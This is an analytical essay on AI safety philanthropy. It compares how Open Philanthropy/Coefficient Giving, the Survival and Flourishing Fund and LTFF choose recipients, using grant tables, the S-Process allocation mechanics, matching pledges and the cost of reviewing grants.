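Public grant records allow a rough test of the funder's reputation. The table covers a sample of AI grants from about January to June 2025, drawn from Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants and Good Ventures' records. The sample contains 41 grants worth $53.7 million in total. The table sorts them by the type of person or organization that does the work, even if another body receives the payment.

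| Recipient type | Grants | Share of grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | 14 | 34% | $21.1 million | 39% |
| Established organizations | 14 | 34% | $24.3 million | 45% |
| Small or new nonprofits | 11 | 27% | $8.1 million | 15% |
| Companies | 1 | 2% | $223,000 | under 1% |
| Hackathon prizewinners | 1 | 2% | $20,000 | under 1% |

Universities and established organizations received 68% of the grants and 85% of the money, so the reputation holds for this sample. No grant went to an independent researcher. The largest grant, $8.3 million, went to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the next largest, $5.4 million, went to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative. The mean grant was $1.3 million and the median about $584,000, more than twice SFF's median for 2025. The mean was similar over a longer period, with Open Philanthropy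 having made more than 320 AI grants worth over $450 million by the spring of 2025, or about $1.4 million each.

The university money was concentrated in a few places, with groups at Berkeley receiving six of the 14 grants and 35% of the money. This weakens the argument that funding universities brings outside scrutiny, because Berkeley already has many AI safety researchers. Among the established organizations, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) received four grants totaling $7.2 million.

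Several cases were hard to classify. Open Philanthropy listed a $680,000 grant for research on AI benchmarks under the name of Daniel Kang, a professor at the University of Illinois. The table counts it as a university grant. Counting it as a grant to an individual would bring individuals' share of the money to 1%. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university researchers, received $59,400 for a Berkeley laboratory, which the table also counts as university money. The $20,000 for hackathon prizes was listed without an organization.

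The line between established and small organizations matters much more. The table lists the research groups Epoch AI, Redwood Research and SecureBio and the training program MATS as established, although all are far younger and smaller than RAND. If all four counted as small or new, that category's share of the money would rise from 15% to 26%. Adding GovAI, which became independent of Oxford only in 2021, would raise it to 40% and leave 60% for universities and established organizations together.

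The headings in the database also affect the result. The table omits a June 2025 grant of $25.6 million to the training organization BlueDot Impact, equal to nearly half the sample's total, because Open Philanthropy filed it under "Global Catastrophic Risks". The boundary between the headings can look arbitrary. ML4Good received $140,382 for AI safety bootcamps under the AI heading and $954,911 for the same kind of work under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* lists more grants of this kind, such as $6.65 million for FAR.AI's field-building and $1.7 million for a summer fellowship run by the nonprofit PIBBSS.

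Adding six of these AI-related grants from April to June 2025 to the sample cuts the universities' share from 39% to 24%. Established organizations would have 63% if BlueDot and FAR.AI were counted among them. These figures therefore support Open Philanthropy's reputation for funding institutions better than its reputation for funding universities.

An earlier classification of the same records shows how rough such figures are. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) sorted the funder's grants by topic, mostly from their titles, and warned that there were definitely errors. It found $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024 by October, while the funder later reported $46 million for the full year. Some of the difference may come from grants made late in the year, and some from grants missing from the list or filed elsewhere.

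### Money for individuals

The sample contains no independent researchers partly because Open Philanthropy usually paid individuals through separate programs. Its AI Fellowship supported doctoral students, with the classes of 2019 to 2022 receiving a total of $7.5 million, according to Open Philanthropy's figures. The career-transition program, which BlueDot now runs, helped people study or do projects to prepare for the field.

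Open Philanthropy also made some grants directly to individuals. It gave $113,372 to a group for work and study related to AI risk, and $223,000 to Lee Foster for a database of attempts to misuse language models. The public records list the group's grant as a single entry, so counting entries underestimates how many people received support.

Other individuals received the money through nonprofits. Open Philanthropy made three grants, totaling $408,971, to three different nonprofits for research led by Owain Evans on whether AI models can have situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and what situation they are in (Longterm Wiki, *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research*). In July 2024 FAR.AI received a grant for several independent researchers' projects, with Ethan Perez as their mentor (Longterm Wiki, *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)*). His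 role addresses one of the main objections to independent research, the lack of mentorship.

Open Philanthropy also relied on other grantmakers to choose which individuals to fund. It gave $7.78 million over two years for LTFF and a related fund to regrant, according to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support*. The reputations of Open Philanthropy and LTFF therefore partly reflect a division of labor.

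FAR.AI received $12 million from Open Philanthropy for its own regranting program. It offers grants to academics and independent researchers, but its staff have little time for evaluation and consider only people nominated by experts with a strong track record. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* lists four recipients, all at universities (Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich). Their projects range from explaining the decisions of superhuman game-playing systems to protecting safety training against people who try to undo it. The money passed through a nonprofit but still went to universities, perhaps because the experts nominated academics they already knew.

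### The 2026 expansion and new founders

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building more than doubled in 2025, from $168 million the year before. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Coefficient Giving says it is moving this fast mainly because its leaders think transformative AI may arrive soon and expect other donors to bring much more money into the field. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so it wants them to grow before that money arrives.

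Much of Coefficient Giving's new money goes to organizations it already supports. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to evade human control, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to propose larger budgets, including more computing power and competitive salaries. More than half of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

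It is also putting large sums into organizations that barely exist yet. Besides the $160 million for Resolution, it approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after their first conversation. LTFF typically took more than twice as long to answer applicants for grants hundreds of times smaller.

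In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who could start ambitious AI safety projects. Ryan Fugate led the work. Coefficient Giving is especially interested in staff at the leading AI companies, many of whom it thinks could do more good by founding something. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, Coefficient Giving's technical safety staff also look for missing projects and pitch them to possible grantees, and MATS fellows help them work out which new organizations the field needs.

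This is a considerable change from the 2025 RFP, which set a higher bar for new organizations. Coefficient Giving now considers creating organizations that it thinks should exist part of its job. In AI policy, it similarly closed its governance RFP in January 2026 and moved more staff time to finding and filling gaps itself, according to a notice reproduced in Granted AI's *Request for Proposals*.

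The description "universities and established organizations" fits 2025 better than 2026. The three largest grants that Coefficient Giving highlighted in September 2026 went to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch AI, none of which is a university. The funder picked these examples, so they don't show what share of the year's money went to universities. Still, they suggest that the funder now cares more about whether a strong team can use a large sum quickly than about how long its organization has existed.

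EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund also wants more new organizations, but it starts with small pilot grants, while Coefficient Giving is prepared to commit millions at the outset to people with strong records. Starting small limits the loss if a project fails, whereas the failure of an institute could waste years of work by people who are hard to replace. But senior researchers may refuse to leave a well-paid job for a small grant that might not be renewed.

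### Overheads, slow hiring and dependence on one funder

Institutions are expensive to fund. American universities add a charge for buildings and administration to research grants. On federal grants this charge often exceeds 50% of the direct cost of the research, although private foundations usually pay much less. A $1.5 million grant pays for $1 million of research if the charge is 50%, and $1.36 million if it is 10%. An independent researcher working from home has few such costs.

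Nonprofits cost more than independent researchers too. FAR.AI's grant averages $9.6 million a year. Divided among 30 researchers, that would be about $320,000 each, more than three times LTFF's typical stipend of $100,000. But the grant also pays for fellows and a governance team, so the true cost per researcher is lower. The stipend, meanwhile, doesn't cover management and often doesn't cover computing power, which someone has to provide if the research needs them. The extra cost of an institution is easier to justify for large experiments and training programs than for theoretical work that one person can do with a laptop.

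Universities can also be slow to hire and are often poorly equipped to employ engineers. Open Philanthropy's main solution was to fund a nonprofit alongside the university. After talking to professors and students, it concluded that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support, and gave BERI $250,000 to hire machine learning engineers for the center. Another grant, of $705,000 in November 2019, included a year's support for machine learning researchers on BERI's payroll, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*. The practice continued in 2025, when Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley's InterACT Lab $775,000 through the university and $59,400 through BERI.

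This workaround does not speed up doctoral training. A professor who won a start-up package in 2025 might open a laboratory in 2026 and see the first students graduate around 2031. If transformative AI arrives within a few years, as Coefficient Giving's leaders think it may, those students will finish too late to affect it. Training researchers was a reason to fund CHAI in 2016, but it is a much weaker reason on such a timeline. Grants for computing power or for a two-year project in an existing laboratory can produce results sooner, and the RFP offered both.

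Dependence on one funder is harder to fix. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET in 2019 and 2021, including one of $8 million, add up to $101.9 million. CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at "more than $100 million", so other donors apparently supplied only a small part. Most of FAR.AI's funding for 2025 evidently came from Open Philanthropy too. FAR.AI named five principal supporters when it announced more than $30 million in commitments for that year, but Open Philanthropy's two grants, of $28.7 million and $6.65 million, total $35.35 million. One of the other four supporters was CSET, which Open Philanthropy had also funded.

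An organization with one main donor may avoid work that the donor dislikes, and it may have to shrink quickly if the donor loses interest. Open Philanthropy has sometimes given "exit grants" to ease the loss of its funding. One gave the Center for AI Safety about a year of operating money, according to Open Philanthropy, and another gave $916,374 to the education nonprofit Non-Trivial. A year gives an organization time to look for other donors, though it may not be enough to replace a very large one.

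Coefficient Giving can reply that its grants often cover several years and that some of these organizations would not exist without it. It also hopes that new philanthropists will share the cost. But for now, its expansion makes its largest grantees harder for anyone else to support. Redwood's new grant averages more than $35 million a year, about as much as SFF recommended for all 88 of its grants in 2025.

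## The case for funding small nonprofits: the Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF divided its 2025 money among 88 recipients, most of them small nonprofits. A nonprofit with a few employees has some of the advantages of both individuals and institutions. Unlike a lone researcher, it has staff who can supervise and correct one another, and it can usually hire engineers faster than a university can. With general support, it can also drop a failing project without asking its funder first. A funder that makes many small grants supports many separate attempts, so it loses little if any one of them fails.

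New organizations have short track records, however, and well-informed people often disagree about them, so a committee that needs broad agreement will tend to turn down the unusual ones. Most of what SFF has published in its own defense explains how it handles this problem. It asks a varied group of evaluators, called Recommenders, and lets each of them direct some of the money. SFF designed this procedure to favor applicants that at least one Recommender is excited to fund over those that every Recommender finds acceptable. LTFF's managers had a similar preference, but they still averaged their scores. SFF says its evaluators are independent, change regularly and may support work outside the donor's priorities.

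In the second round of 2021, SFF distributed $9.6 million on the advice of six Recommenders. One of them later wrote that each of the six, acting alone, would have returned a substantial part of the money to the donors for lack of good options. Together they spent nearly everything. Perhaps the group's variety helped, with each Recommender seeing opportunities that the others missed. But an applicant needed only one of the six to think it better than nothing, so the result also suggests that the bar was low when money was plentiful.

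### How the S-Process works

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund can submit its single form at any time of year. The form also serves as a request for a Speculation Grant, a quick early grant that normally also admits the applicant to the main round. The fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* says the program began in 2022 with $4 million and about 20 volunteers, called "Speculators". By early 2025 it had $20 million and about 40 Speculators, according to the fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. Any one Speculator can approve a grant, sometimes within a week, and most recipients have the money within a month of approval. More than 95% of the applications that Recommenders evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. Recommenders can also add an application themselves, though the fund says this is rare.

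SFF deducts the Speculation Grant from whatever the round later recommends, but a recipient keeps the whole grant even if the recommendation is smaller. An organization with a $50,000 Speculation Grant and a $120,000 recommendation gets another $70,000. In 2025, seven recipients had Speculation Grants larger than their recommendations, by $590,000 in total. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, had a Speculation Grant of $235,000 and a recommendation of $85,000. More than half of the Speculation Grants on the 2025 list were for $40,000 or less, so they served mainly to get organizations into the round. PIBBSS, for example, had a Speculation Grant of $20,000 and a recommendation of $1.01 million.

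Speculators have a reason to choose carefully, because their budgets depend on how Recommenders later judge their grants. In SFF's example, a Speculator with $200,000 approves a grant of $50,000. After the round, software values the grant on a scale where the most valuable dollar that anyone received counts as $1. If the grant is worth $33,000 on this scale, and Tallinn has set aside three times the total value of all Speculation Grants to replenish budgets, the Speculator gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000 and has a new budget of $249,000. A grant worth less than about $16,700 would have shrunk the budget. Speculators can still back whatever they like, but those who want more money to give have to predict what Recommenders will value. That probably discourages some of the unusual bets that the rest of the procedure is meant to protect.

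SFF and the donor then invite the Recommenders, who in 2025 worked in three tracks called Main, Freedom and Fairness. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant. For each applicant they consider, they draw a value curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. In 2021 the software gave them three settings: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends in between. The Recommenders discuss their largest disagreements in a series of long meetings and can revise their curves until the last meeting ends.

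The donor also draws curves to show how much to rely on each Recommender. In the 2021 round, the most trusted Recommender directed about twice as much money as the least trusted. The software then simulated the spending. Recommenders took turns, and on each turn the software assigned $1,000 to the applicant for whom it would do the most good according to that Recommender's curves, given what the applicant had already received, until the money ran out. The S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", is named after this step. The donor can repeat it with different levels of trust in each Recommender. In 2025 Tallinn could also make final adjustments to the amounts. He can still fund applicants that the process rejected.

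### A worked example

Suppose two Recommenders, Mia and Omar, have $200,000 to divide among three applicants, Alder, Birch and Cedar. The donor trusts Mia and Omar equally, so each directs $100,000. Each rates the value of an applicant's first dollar from 0 to 10, and the value of a further dollar falls by one point for every $50,000 the applicant receives.

| Applicant | Mia's rating | Omar's rating | Average | Grant if the ratings are averaged | Grant under the S-Process |
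|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10 | 6 | 8 | $125,000 | $75,000 |
| Birch | 9 | 5 | 7 | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Cedar | 0 | 10 | 5 | $0 | $100,000 |

With averaged ratings, the first $50,000 goes to Alder, which lowers the value of its next dollar from 8 to 7, the same as Birch's. Alder and Birch then split the remaining $150,000 equally, and the last dollar each receives is worth 5.5. Cedar gets nothing because its first dollar is worth only 5.

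Under the S-Process, Mia spends $50,000 on Alder, which lowers the value she places on its next dollar to 9, and splits the other $50,000 between Alder and Birch. Omar spends his $100,000 on Cedar, because the last dollar is still worth 8 to him, while Alder's first dollar is worth only 6. Cedar gets the largest grant, although Mia thinks it is worthless. Alder, which they both like, gets less than it would have if their valuations had been averaged.

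The donor can soften this result by trusting Mia more. If Mia directs $150,000 and Omar $50,000, Alder gets $100,000 and the other two get $50,000 each. But Mia can't block Cedar, even if she thinks it would do harm, because her rating can't go below zero. The 2021 software had the same limitation. Recommenders who thought a project was dangerous had to persuade its supporters not to fund it, and one recommender later suggested allowing negative values.

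SFF publishes amounts by track and not by Recommender, so outsiders can't see how often one enthusiastic Recommender decided a grant. But 30 of the 88 recipients in 2025 got all their SFF money from the Recommenders of only one of the three tracks. At least two Recommenders publicly disowned the $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, the largest recommendation to a company that year, and at least one disowned the $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology, but both grants went ahead.

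In the 2025 round, a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which averaged everyone's curves with equal weight, directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. Nearly a third of that went to FAR.AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Open Philanthropy was already funding on a larger scale. In this case, at least, averaging favored organizations that had impressed other funders, much as the argument for enthusiasts predicts.

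The value curves unintentionally disadvantage applicants who request less money. With a straight-line curve, the 500,000th dollar is still worth half as much as the first to an organization that could use up to $1 million, but worth nothing to one that could use only $500,000. The software will therefore normally stop before filling the smaller request. In 2021, applicants benefited from asking for a lot and having a credible plan for spending it. SFF was planning to let Recommenders draw curves of other shapes, which would reduce the problem, although people would presumably still anchor on the amount requested.

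### The 2025 list by size and recipient type

The table groups the 2025 recommendations by size.

| Size of recommendation | Recipients | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | 18 | $1.1 million | 3% |
| $100,000 to $249,999 | 26 | $4.1 million | 12% |
| $250,000 to $499,999 | 19 | $6.3 million | 18% |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | 17 | $11.6 million | 34% |
| $1 million or more | 8 | $11.3 million | 33% |

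Half of the recommendations were below $250,000, but together they account for only 15% of the money. Most of the money went to organizations with recommendations of over $500,000. The eight largest recommendations include those for the AI Policy Institute ($1.64 million), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ($1.61 million), the biosecurity project SecureDNA ($1.5 million) and Palisade Research ($1.13 million).

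The next table sorts the same money by recipient type. As with Open Philanthropy's grants, the hard part is deciding which nonprofits count as established. The table begins with RAND, FAR.AI, GovAI, MATS and SecureBio, each of which either counts as established in the earlier sample or received very large grants from Open Philanthropy.

| Recipient type | Recipients | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
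| Researchers listed by name | 3 | $690,000 | 2.0% |
| Universities paid directly | 3 | $582,000 | 1.7% |
| Companies | 4 | $1.07 million | 3.1% |
| Five established organizations | 5 | $3.74 million | 10.9% |
| All others, mostly small nonprofits | 73 | $28.26 million | 82.3% |

The 82% is too high because the last row includes some well-known organizations. Moving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the evaluation group METR, the Center for AI Safety and its lobbying arm, the Centre for Effective Altruism and two teams at Rethink Priorities out of that row would lower it to 72%. A strict reader might also move Lightcone Infrastructure, SecureDNA, the Foundation for American Innovation, the Center for Humane Technology and the forecasting platform Metaculus, which would leave 58%. That is still more than the 40% that small nonprofits get in the sample of Open Philanthropy's grants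 under the most generous definition. These figures support SFF's reputation for funding small nonprofits, though "small" describes its recipients in general better than the ones that get most of its money.

RAND, one of the best-known research institutes in the United States, is the clearest exception. Its recommended grant of $1.02 million is larger than those of 81 other recipients. The money is for a single center at RAND, but that center is still supported by a large institution. SFF's rules allow this, since a large organization or university can submit several applications if each comes from a separate laboratory or project.

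Some other recipients are larger than their SFF grants suggest. SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI, about 3% of the $28.7 million that FAR.AI received from Open Philanthropy in the same year. It recommended $311,000 for the AI governance group at Oxford, which had already received $5.4 million from Open Philanthropy. SFF is a minor second donor to organizations like these, and its money probably contributes more to their independence than to their size.

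The four companies are Ovelle Bio, Ulyssean, Augur and Seldon Labs. There may be more, because the list does not give recipients' legal forms and both charities and companies use "Inc." in their names. SFF can give a company a grant or invest in it. A company applying in 2026 had to be already incorporated and have its own bank account, and SFF was most ready to fund companies in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

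The three universities are Cornell, Oxford and Toronto. Two more projects with university ties, the Oxford China Policy Lab and a collaboration with a cybersecurity center at Berkeley, get their money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). Including them raises the university share from 1.7% to 4.2%, compared with 39% in the sample of Open Philanthropy's grants. If other sponsors also passed money to universities, the amount would have to be far larger to close that gap.

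The individuals are David Lorell, James Payor and John Wentworth, a former LTFF grantee. The grants recommended for them average $230,000, more than twice the stipend that LTFF considered typical, so some of the money may pay for assistants or cover more than one year. The Eisenstat Research Program, with $593,000, also appears to be built around one researcher. Counting it as an individual would bring the individual share to 3.7%.

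Between 31 and 35 recipients get their money through another organization, depending on whether one counts those paid through a charity that may be the recipient itself under a different legal name. Either way, they account for about a third of the money. Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, handles the money for seven projects and half the money for an eighth. SFF recommended $1.31 million for Lightcone Infrastructure's own work, and Lightcone handles another $1.2 million for Lorell, Wentworth and two other projects. Counted by payee, Lightcone would be SFF's largest recipient, at $2.5 million, but nearly half of that pays for other people's work.

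SFF also simulated how its Recommenders would spend more money, and published the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). With another $15 million, the largest additions would have been $1.21 million for METR, $950,000 for SecureBio and $840,000 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Payees not on the original list would have received only about $1.5 million. The simulation left out small additions, and some of the sponsors it listed may have been receiving money for new projects. Still, most of the extra money would apparently have gone to organizations that SFF already supported. SFF's preference for small recipients may therefore depend partly on its small budget.

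### Matching pledges

In 2025 SFF began to offer part of its money as matching pledges, which depend on outside donations. Applicants choose whether to take part, how much SFF gives for each outside dollar (from $0.25 to $4), and the deadline by which they must receive the outside donations. According to SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, the aims include bringing in more donors and deferring to them, to some extent, on how much a grantee should receive.

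Twenty-nine recipients on the 2025 list had matching pledges, worth $8.83 million in total, and most chose a rate of one to one. A further $880,000 was in Speculation Grants with matching conditions.

| Recipient | Maximum pledge | SFF money per outside dollar | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $719,000 | $0.25 | $2.88 million |
| GovAI | $696,000 | $0.25 | $2.78 million |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,392,000 | $1 | $1.39 million |
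| Palisade Research | $928,000 | $1 | $928,000 |
| Flourishing Future Foundation | $270,000 | $3 | $90,000 |

The 29 recipients would have needed about $15.4 million from other donors to claim every pledge in full. FAR.AI, GovAI, Lightcone Infrastructure and the Effective Institutions Project, which all chose the lowest rate, account for $9.1 million of this.

The software favors low matching rates, even though they seem worse for the recipient. It boosted the evaluations of applicants who accepted matching because it counted the good that the outside money would do. At a rate of $0.25, every dollar from SFF comes with four dollars from other donors, so the pledge can look far more valuable than an ordinary grant of the same size. An organization that expects to raise several million dollars anyway can accept this condition with little risk, but a new group with no other donors either can't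 or has to choose a high rate, which presumably brings a smaller boost.

Matching therefore favors applicants who are already good at raising money, which is awkward for a funder known for backing small organizations. About half of the pledged money was for recipients recommended for $1 million or more. The boost is justified only if the pledge attracts new donations. If other donors would have given the same amount without it, the software credits SFF with money it did not bring in. If those donors would otherwise have supported a different safety nonprofit, the recipient gains but the field may not.

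Some of the recommendations are also less generous than they look because they include conditional pledges. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Palisade and PIBBSS would receive money beyond their Speculation Grants only if they met the conditions. PIBBSS was guaranteed only $20,000 of its $1.01 million until it found other donors. The last deadlines for meeting the conditions passed at the end of September 2026.

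There is a good argument for accepting these drawbacks. Several of Coefficient Giving's grantees depend heavily on one donor, and a small nonprofit that depends entirely on Tallinn is in the same position. A matching pledge gives the nonprofit a reason to look for other supporters while it still has time. The pledge also lets other donors correct the Recommenders' judgment, since an organization that only one enthusiast believes in will find it hard to claim the full amount.

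### The 2026 rounds

SFF expanded in 2026. It kept the previous year's three tracks, which make up the main round, and estimated that they would distribute $14 million to $28 million. Tallinn was the only donor at the time. Moskovitz has since joined him, and the main round has grown to $63 million, more than twice the upper estimate. Tallinn's share alone, $34 million, exceeds the upper estimate.

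It also added three theme rounds, each with an estimated budget of $2 million to $4 million and its own Recommenders. These rounds are meant to reach organizations that earlier rounds might not have supported.

| Theme | SFF's reason for including it | Application deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | AI may speed up the move to clean energy but also increases demand for energy | June 10, 2026 |
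| Animal welfare | The way people treat animals now may influence how AI systems treat sentient beings | June 24, 2026 |
| Human self-enhancement and empowerment | People with greater abilities, especially intelligence, could keep pace with AI | July 8, 2026 |

None of the theme rounds requires a project to involve AI. An animal welfare group could apply for work on new proteins, for example, and a climate group for work on restoring ecosystems. The theme rounds should therefore not be counted in any total for AI safety. They are also small, at most $12 million for all three. SFF expected to announce the main recommendations in September and the theme-round recommendations by the end of November, and to pay the theme-round grants by March 2027.

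The new themes give SFF more kinds of applicant, but the larger main round may not. If the 2026 Recommenders behave like those in the 2025 simulation, most of the additional money will go to organizations that would have received something anyway. These organizations would get larger grants, and some would soon no longer be small. More strong applicants would reduce this effect. Moskovitz's money might also attract organizations that used to apply only to Coefficient Giving.

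### Long waits and uncertain renewal

An S-Process round takes six to eight months, which is too long for a small nonprofit with three months of salaries in the bank. An organization that applied just before the April 2026 deadline may not get its money until December. SFF ran two general rounds a year from 2020 to 2023 but has run only one a year since 2024, so an applicant that misses a round can lose a year.

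SFF addresses this problem with Speculation Grants, which are fast even by LTFF's standards. They solve it completely only for organizations that need little money. An applicant that needs $300,000 to hire two people and receives $20,000 in the spring must still wait for the round, and may not be able to promise anyone a job in the meantime.

Renewal is also uncertain, because recipients have to submit a new application for each round and past support does not guarantee future support. The total awarded has varied widely too, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcements.

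| Year | S-Process rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | 2 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | 2 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | 2 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | 2 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | 1, plus one for AI hardware safeguards | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | 1 | $34.9 million |

The total fell by 43% in 2024. Without the $9.6 million that another program, Lightspeed Grants, organized for Tallinn in 2023, the drop would still be more than a quarter. SFF's estimates are little help in planning, since it has often given more than it expected to, and organizations can't hire on the basis of money they don't know is coming. In 2024 it estimated at most $15 million for its general round and distributed almost $20 million.

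Small nonprofits cannot easily absorb these swings, because they have few other donors and small reserves. The money also comes mostly from one person, whose fortune may depend on the industry that many of the grantees want to restrain. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is heavily exposed to AI, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose most of their value within two years. If that happened, SFF's two donors could become poorer at the same time. One commenter replied that safety funding might be worth much less in such a world anyway. That may be true if AI progress stalls, but it would not help the employees of a nonprofit that has to close.

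### Changing evaluators and thin evaluation

SFF changes its Recommenders for every round. Six of the twelve Recommenders in 2024 agreed to be named, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Three of them, Irene Solaiman, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, returned in 2025. The other three, all from the Main track, did not, unless they served anonymously.

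Because of this turnover, the one Recommender who strongly supported an applicant's grant last year may be gone. An organization that everyone rates fairly well can survive such a change more easily than one that depends on a single supporter, so the unusual projects that the S-Process helps start are also the most likely to lose their funding. LTFF's managers served for longer, so an individual renewing a grant would often deal with someone who already knew the work. But turnover also lets new Recommenders consider a rejected applicant, and it keeps a few people from shaping the field for years. Tallinn, who chooses how far to trust each Recommender, and the Speculators, whose budgets carry over from round to round, also provide some continuity.

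The Recommenders also have little time. In the 2021 round, usually only one person investigated an applicant in any depth, and only for a few hours. One Recommender thought that some organizations had received six- or seven-figure grants on remarkably little evidence, and that the Recommenders had relied on reputations and personal connections instead. That helps organizations they have heard of and hurts newcomers, whom a fund for small nonprofits should want to find. The same Recommender suggested paying assistants to investigate every applicant before the first meeting.

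Knowledgeable evaluators often work for the organizations that apply. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, both Main track Recommenders in 2025, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received one of the largest recommendations. Only $46,000 of its $1.61 million came from the Main track. Under the rules of the 2021 round, Recommenders with a conflict of interest could answer questions about an organization but could not direct money to it. This rule prevents the most direct kind of favoritism, but an applicant close to a Recommender can lose the recommendation of the person who may know its work best.

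## Do funders choose their recipients, or do staff time and law decide?

Staff time and US tax law may explain whom the three funders support, though all three defend their choices on the merits. Reviewing a hundred small grants takes longer than reviewing two large ones, and the law makes some recipients much harder to pay than others. A funder could believe that independent researchers do the best work and still give nearly all its money to organizations, because it lacks the staff or the legal means to fund individuals. If these constraints explain the funders' choices, a funder that gains staff or a better legal arrangement should start supporting recipients it used to avoid.

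### The cost of reviewing small grants

If every grant review takes 20 hours, giving away $10 million in $40,000 grants takes 250 reviews and 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Giving away the same amount in $2 million grants takes five reviews and 100 hours, or less than three weeks. Larger grants probably get longer reviews, so the table also includes results under other assumptions.

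| Assumption about review time | Hours per $40,000 grant | Hours per $2 million grant | Total hours, small grants | Total hours, large grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every grant | 20 | 20 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Doubles when the grant is four times as large | 20 | 141 | 5,000 | 707 |
| Quick check for small grants, long review for large ones | 5 | 100 | 1,250 | 500 |
| Grows in proportion to the grant | 20 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

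Large grants take less review time per dollar than small ones, unless review time grows in proportion to grant size. If it did, reviewing a single $2 million grant would take more than half a working year.

Judging by the funders' own figures, review time seems to grow much more slowly than that. In the year to March 2023, LTFF made 263 grants averaging $34,600 with about one and a half full-time-equivalent staff. At 1,800 hours a year each, that is about ten hours per grant, including time spent on rejected applications. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025 and made more than 200 grants that year, averaging less than $800,000. That comes to at most 27 hours per grant. Its grants were about twenty times as large as LTFF's but took less than three times as long, so LTFF spent almost nine times as many hours per dollar. These estimates are rough,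 and neither includes operations staff.

Open calls add to the work because someone has to read the applications that fail. The project grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for its first $1 million and funded 33 of them, according to Manifund, which houses it. Spending one hour on each application would come to nearly 18 hours per grant. Some larger funders avoid this work by not inviting applications. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, finds most of its grantees itself and doesn't respond to most proposals. That saves time but shuts out people the staff have never heard of.

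Still, a large funder could afford the extra hours. At $100 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $500,000, or 5% of the $10 million. Lightcone Commons, the platform that handled most of LTFF's remaining money, also normally charges donors 5%, with 3% for itself and 2% for its evaluators.

Small grants can also take much less than 20 hours of staff time. BlueDot Impact, which now runs Coefficient Giving's career-transition program, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 1, 2026, nearly all of them that year and averaging about $7,200. Applying for one of its Rapid Grants takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes five days on average. Manifund counts only one full-time equivalent working on BlueDot's grants, which would mean little more than an hour per grant. Even if two or three people do this work, BlueDot reviews grants far faster than LTFF did. It presumably makes more mistakes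 as a result, though each one wastes little money because the grants are small.

Funders seem to make larger grants when their money grows faster than their capacity to evaluate. SFF had twelve Recommenders in both 2025 and 2026, but the amount recommended in its main round grew by 84%. The number of grants rose by only 31%, from 88 to 115, so the mean grant rose from $390,000 to about $549,000. The mean grant on Coefficient Giving's main public AI list rose from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million for the 2026 grants listed by November, although that list is incomplete. Grants may have grown because evaluators were busy, or because the organizations had grown and could use more money.

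### Dollars per staff member

If large grants save so much time, funders that make them should give out far more money per employee. The table divides Manifund's totals for 2025 by its staff estimates for 2026.

| Funder | Mean grant | Dollars per staff member | Grants per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | about $15 million | – |
| Coefficient Giving | $1.8 million | $5.5 million | 3 |
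| SFF | $390,000 | $3.5 million | 9 |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | $3.3 million | – |
| Manifund | $42,000 | $3.0 million | 72 |
| LTFF | $58,000 | $1.2 million | 20 |

Coefficient Giving moves less than twice as much money per staff member as Manifund, even though its mean grant is about forty times larger. Manifund's two staff have little evaluating to do because its regrantors and individual donors choose the projects. The top entry in the table is a multi-donor fund run mostly by one person, and Manifund could only estimate the fund's total.

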